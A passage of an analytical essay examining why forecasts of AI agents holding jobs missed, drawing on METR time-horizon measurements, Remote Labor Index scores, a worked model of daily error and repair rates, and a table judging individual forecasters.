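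A rough calculation supports his figure for OpenAI. Fitting METR's curve to the two October success rates, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match may be luck, because such a curve always fits two points exactly and 16 minutes is far below both task lengths.

Even so, the factor of 33 probably exaggerates the gap, because an 80% horizon is sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which a badly worded request can cause. The gap is smaller at 50%, where OpenAI's two and a quarter hours is about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Mythos Preview, a different company's model. METR times people who are new to the project, and OpenAI's estimates may assume staff who know it well. According to Naam, METR thought an expert might be up to ten times as fast as the people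 it timed, so a sevenfold gap is within what METR expected. That gap mostly concerns how to read the benchmark and doesn't show that agents get worse over a long period of work.

METR has started to test work that a computer can't easily check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on the update. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and scores kept rising exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

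Models did worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Judgement seems to be improving too, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

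### The arithmetic of long service

Suppose an AI bookkeeper has a 1% chance each working day of making a serious error, such as paying a supplier twice. It looks excellent on any given day. But if the days are independent, its chance of getting through a 250-day working year without a serious error is 0.99^250, or about 8%. On average, it makes two or three such errors a year.

Now suppose that it notices and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm. The daily chance of a harmful error drops to 0.1%, and the chance of a clean year rises to 78%. In general, if p is the daily chance of an error, c the share that the bookkeeper repairs in time and n the number of days:

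chance of a clean year = (1 − p × (1 − c))^n

| Daily chance of a serious error | Share repaired in time | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 8% |
| 1% | Half | 29% |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 78% |
| 0.1% | None | 78% |
| 0.1% | Nine in ten | 98% |

Fixing nine out of ten errors leaves the same number as making a tenth as many and fixing none. Human workers also rely on errors being fixed. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. A bookkeeper who makes 20 simple entries a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes about 25 mistakes a year. She keeps her job because she or the accountant finds most of them before they matter.

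The calculation assumes that an error on one day doesn't change the chance of an error on another. This is false for agents in several ways, as GPT-5's results suggest. If an agent always fails certain tasks, its errors will cluster in the companies that need those tasks done. Suppose half of all companies have a kind of transaction that the AI bookkeeper can't handle. It makes a serious error on 2% of days at those companies and none at the others. The average is still 1% a day, but about 50% of the agents now go a year without a serious error, instead of 8%. The others make five on average, and almost all of them make at least one. An employer can't know in advance which kind of company she has.

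Errors can also lead to more errors, as when a mistaken balance from January carries over into February. This makes a bad year much worse than the average of two or three errors suggests, but it doesn't change the chance of an error-free year, which has no first error to cause others.

The least certain assumption is that the agent repairs nine errors in ten. An agent that can't recognise a type of mistake will miss it every time, so the errors it leaves are the same few mistakes repeated, not a random tenth. A second agent running on the same model will miss many of them too, as happened in Anthropic's office shop. A human accountant misses different mistakes, so her monthly check of the books may be more useful than a second agent's daily one.

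Showing that an agent is this reliable takes a lot of evidence. An employer who wants to be 95% confident that the daily chance of a harmful error is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 working days without one, equivalent to 12 agents each working for a year. Benchmarks provide far less evidence than that. METR says that to measure a 99% horizon it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

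No published chart covers an agent's reliability over a year. Forecasters had to guess how it would follow from peak ability, and most didn't explain their guess.

### Four other explanations

Missed forecasts don't prove that the forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence. There are other possible explanations. Agents may not learn on the job, firms may be slow to adopt them, progress may have been slower than forecast, or the statements may have been promotion.

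| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence | Agents score well on tasks that end and do badly in long trials | Both happened |
| Agents don't learn on the job | Agents improve on separate projects but repeat old mistakes in a role | Mostly true, but they also fail at work that needs little learning |
| Firms adopt slowly and restrict access | Agents hold jobs wherever somebody gives them a free hand | No documented case |
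| Progress was slower than forecast | Scores on tasks also miss the forecasts | True for 2025, mostly false for 2026 |
| The statements were promotion | Sellers make the boldest claims and risk little on them | Partly true |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) rose from 2.5% at launch to a reported 41.3% in November 2026, and this rise is the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations. It counts against slow progress as an explanation, at least in 2026. It fits the idea that agents can't learn on the job, because the index's projects are unrelated and so don't test that kind of learning. It also fits the charge that forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence, since no agent that year could hold a job.

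The Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on the index's projects that take people longer, which rules out the simplest version of the charge, that agents do well on short work and badly on long work. In METR's formula, this means that β is about zero, so the chance of success is the same at every length and the time horizon doesn't exist. METR points to a similar result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, where a task's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. One of METR's main authors says he still doesn't know why.

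The likely reason is that a long project isn't the same as a long job. An animated film may take a freelancer 60 hours because there are many frames to draw, and an agent with the right tool can produce them in minutes. In a job, the hours matter because things happen during them, such as a supplier going bankrupt, a manager changing her mind, or a decision from March turning out to be wrong in June. The RLI is therefore consistent with the charge that forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence only if sustained competence means coping with changes and with one's own past mistakes.

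A closely related idea is that agents can't learn on the job, which explains why an agent might do well in its first week and still be no better after six months. But it can't explain every failure, because agents have ordinary weaknesses as well as poor memories. The models Hong tested at Epoch AI fell short of its standard on single tasks, where no one would have had time to learn. At OpenAI, agents launched training runs successfully only about a third of the time.

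Slow adoption explains why company earnings have barely changed and why few agents had their own accounts by April 2026, but not why agents did badly where nobody held them back. The agent Luna had a shop, a credit card and $100,000, and still forgot its own attendance policy. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

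Progress in 2025 was slower than some had forecast. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that the curve in *AI 2027* would reach four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November. But Mythos Preview had reached three to four hours by the following spring, so the delay was a matter of months.

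In 2026 several careful forecasters were too cautious. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, but METR's study of Anthropic found progress about twice as fast as before. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since METR thought AI probably accounted for most but not all of the extra speed. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think higher spending may explain much of the extra speed.

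If slow progress on tasks had been the only problem, the faster progress of 2026 should have produced at least a few agents that could hold easy jobs. It hasn't, though it may need more time. Zvi reports that Dwarkesh Patel was among those who changed their forecasts after METR's study, in a month when many people shortened theirs.

Promotion accounts for some of the language. "Digital labor" is a sales term, and Klarna was preparing to list its shares when it said its assistant did the work of 700 people. But OpenAI had built agents into its revenue plans, and Meta had moved thousands of employees because of what it expected agents to do. Companies don't usually make such commitments based on claims they know to be false. *AI 2027* came from people with no agent to sell, and its dates were close to those of people who had one. But people can believe a forecast because it suits them, so promotion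 and honest mistakes often go together.

### How far the charge holds

The strongest argument that forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence is that people who build tests kept warning against this inference, and others made it anyway. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks, the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They concluded that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate a whole profession, because the tasks were well defined and mostly self-contained. Yet the June scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions counted one as on track mainly because of a GDPval score. Meta's executives reorganised the company because they were optimistic about coding tools, and Zuckerberg later admitted that they had misjudged the timing.

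The best reply to this charge is that peak ability and sustained competence are less separate than it implies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's graph, attributes longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which are part of holding a job. The trend that forecasters extend is therefore related to sustained competence, though nobody knows how closely. Results from simulated shops also support this reply, since agents that once broke down over a late delivery now trade profitably for a year.

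The reply is strongest for forecasts about the late 2020s, because the forecasters expected much better models by then. It offers little support for claims about 2024 and 2025, when the agents' weaknesses over longer periods were easy to see.

| Forecaster | What the forecast rested on | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | A list of the steps in starting a business | Partly |
| Aschenbrenner | Trends in computing power and scores, and a list of missing abilities | Only in his account of learning a job |
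| Altman and Weil | OpenAI's plans for its products | Mostly not |
| Siemiatkowski | An assistant that handled short, simple cases | Yes |
| Benioff | A product that his company sells | No, promotion fits better |
| Zuckerberg | Optimism about coding agents | Largely, for the 2026 reorganisation |
| Clinton | Expected products and the security problems they raise | No |
| The authors of *AI 2027* | Time horizons, with extra time for real engineering | Only for the step from coding to office work |

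It is unclear whether Suleyman mistook peak ability for sustained competence, because he wrote more about his test than about why an AI would pass it so soon. A list of steps leaves out problems such as unresponsive suppliers and customers who want refunds, which is where the simulated shops of 2025 went wrong. But he expected people to step in a few times, so he hadn't entirely overlooked such problems.

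Some sceptics made the opposite mistake and took agents' failure to do a whole job as a sign that they weren't much good at single tasks either. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within two months, and Marcus's objection that models make things up applies more strongly to whole roles than to single projects.
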